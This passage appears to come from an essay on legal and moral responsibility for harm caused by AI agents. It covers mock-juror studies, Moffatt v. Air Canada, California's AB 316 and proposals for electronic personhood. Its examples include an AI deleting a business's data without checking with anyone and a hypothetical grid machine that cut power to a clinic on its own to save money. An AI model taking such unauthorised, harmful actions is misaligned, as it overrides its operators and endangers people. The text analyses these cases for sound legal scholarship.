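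This looks like the opposite of Carro and Lagnado's result, in which people usually blamed the AI more than its user when the AI chose the crime. The results probably differ because Carro and Lagnado told participants exactly who had chosen what, while Nyilasy and colleagues did not. Without that information, participants seem to have assumed that the AI had less autonomy than the human. If so, a company that keeps poor records of what its AI agents do may leave its employees to take the blame.

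### What jurors do when they can't blame the AI

A court can't order an AI system to pay damages, because AI systems aren't legal persons under current law. Jurors who think the system was at fault have to decide what to do with its share of the damages. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* studied this decision in an experiment with 199 Americans acting as mock jurors.

Each participant learned basic rules about legal fault and then considered two of four cases. In one, an AI system deleted a business's data. In another, criminals used AI to clone a voice and fake a kidnapping. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one case. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the data "without checking with anyone first" and saw no separate reason to blame the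 company. Another gave it 35%, but noted that the AI could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it.

The researchers then told participants that the AI couldn't bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Three participants who had given the same answers about a leaked manuscript now gave very different ones. The last column shows what the victim would receive for a $100,000 loss if a court deducted the victim's own share of the fault.

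| | Victim | Company | User | AI | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | $90,000 |
| One juror, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – | $90,000 |
| Another juror, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – | $88,000 |
| Another juror, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – | $75,000 |

The juror who raised the company's share to 55% treated the company as answerable for its machine. The juror who chose 12%, 47% and 41% kept everyone's shares in the same proportions. In the last row, the company's share fell, and the victim lost $15,000 because the AI was no longer on the list.

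When participants had blamed the AI, the victim or the user took on some of its share of the blame in 73% of cases. That figure includes participants who only kept the other parties' blame in the same proportions, which isn't obviously a mistake. But in 27% of cases, the victim or the user took on more than a proportional share. Some American states still deny compensation to a victim who is even slightly at fault, a rule called contributory negligence. In those states, a juror who shifted just 1% of the blame from the AI to an otherwise faultless victim could cost the victim the whole award.

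The participants filled in an online survey after reading a paragraph about each accident, whereas jurors hear evidence and discuss it together. Still, the experiment gives a reason to doubt that we should be reassured by a machine's inability to take the blame in court, because its share doesn't automatically go to the people who built it.

### What the law says about "the AI did it"

Lawmakers can direct that share to the company. Employers generally have to pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, and a court could treat an AI agent similarly. It could also treat the agent as a defective product. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* notes that the European Union applies strict liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026, so victims won't have to prove that the company was negligent. No American state has a strict liability rule for AI products.

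In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small Canadian case from 2024, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot on its website had told a customer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the chatbot said he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline's policy didn't allow. The tribunal in British Columbia took the airline's argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had been negligent, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

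The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The chatbot had also shown little autonomy. A company might more easily persuade a court that it wasn't to blame if its agent had worked out a harmful plan on its own.

California has barred one version of that argument. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that someone else was partly at fault.

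Suppose the families sued the makers of the grid machine in California. Neither the careless makers nor the careful ones could defend themselves by saying, "We only told it to save money, and it chose the clinic by itself." But the careful makers could show how thoroughly they had tested the machine and argue that they hadn't been negligent. This seems fair, because the machine was equally autonomous in both cases and the makers differed in how careful they were.

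AB 316 doesn't set out how to divide fault among several companies. A law Colorado passed in 2026 does this for some cases of discrimination by automated systems, splitting fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed. The mock-jury researchers suggest going further by letting a victim recover full compensation from any company that deployed or used generative AI without reasonable care, even if others were also at fault. That company would then have to pursue the others for their shares.

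### Electronic persons and criminal machines

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to look into several ways of paying for harm done by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. More radically, it suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots could eventually become "electronic persons" with a duty to make good any damage they caused. The Commission never proposed such a status, and in 2020 the Parliament itself said that it wasn't necessary to give AI systems legal personality.

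In 2017, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant objected to making machines legal persons. They accepted that it was legally possible, because a legal person is whatever a legal system gives rights and duties to, and it doesn't have to be human or conscious. But they worried that a company could use an electronic person to shield itself from liability, and that people harmed by the machine might find that it had no money and that no one else was answerable.

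The grid company, for example, could register its controller as an electronic person with $10,000 in its account. After the deaths, the families would win their case against the machine but collect only $10,000 between them. A law could prevent this by requiring enough insurance, but the same insurance could protect the families without anyone calling the machine a person.

A criminal conviction is supposed to condemn the offender. In a 2019 article, Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch took seriously the idea of punishing AI. They focused mainly on cases where an AI does something that would be a crime if a human did it, but no human is guilty of a crime. They argued that a conviction could express condemnation and show victims that the state took the wrong seriously, and that the threat of losing a valuable machine might make its owners more careful. They also thought there were ways around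 the objection that an AI has no guilty mind, since courts already attribute states of mind to companies, for instance.

Even so, they concluded that punishing AI was probably not worth it. It would require large changes to the law, it might encourage people to treat AI as having rights, and states could get most of the benefits by changing the rules for people. For example, a law could require every dangerous system to have a named person responsible for supervising it. That would suit the grid machine well, provided that the named person had real authority over it, because otherwise the law would create another moral crumple zone.

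The public seems to have conflicting attitudes to punishing machines. In a 2021 article, Gabriel Lima and colleagues reported two studies of 3,559 people's attitudes to electronic personhood. Participants wanted to punish automated agents that caused harm, although they didn't think the agents had mental states. They also doubted that punishment would deter the agents or give anyone retribution, and they didn't want machines to have assets or physical independence, which a penalty could take away. These findings give some support to Danaher's claim that people will keep wanting retribution where they can't have it.

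Legislatures have mostly moved away from legal personhood for AI. A 2022 Idaho law, for example, denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, features of the environment and inanimate objects. The breadth of that list shows that such a law has little to do with blame or with whether an AI has moral understanding.

Legal standing and liability are separate from blame. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, and nobody blames the river for a flood. Local courts may be unable to try a diplomat with immunity who runs someone over, but the diplomat is no less to blame. Under strict liability, the careful makers of the grid machine might have to compensate the families even though they did nothing wrong.

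So the families' lawyers would be right to tell them that they can't sue the machine. The lawyers would be right even if the machine understood exactly what it had done to the families, because the court would reject the claim without considering how the machine had weighed the patients' lives.
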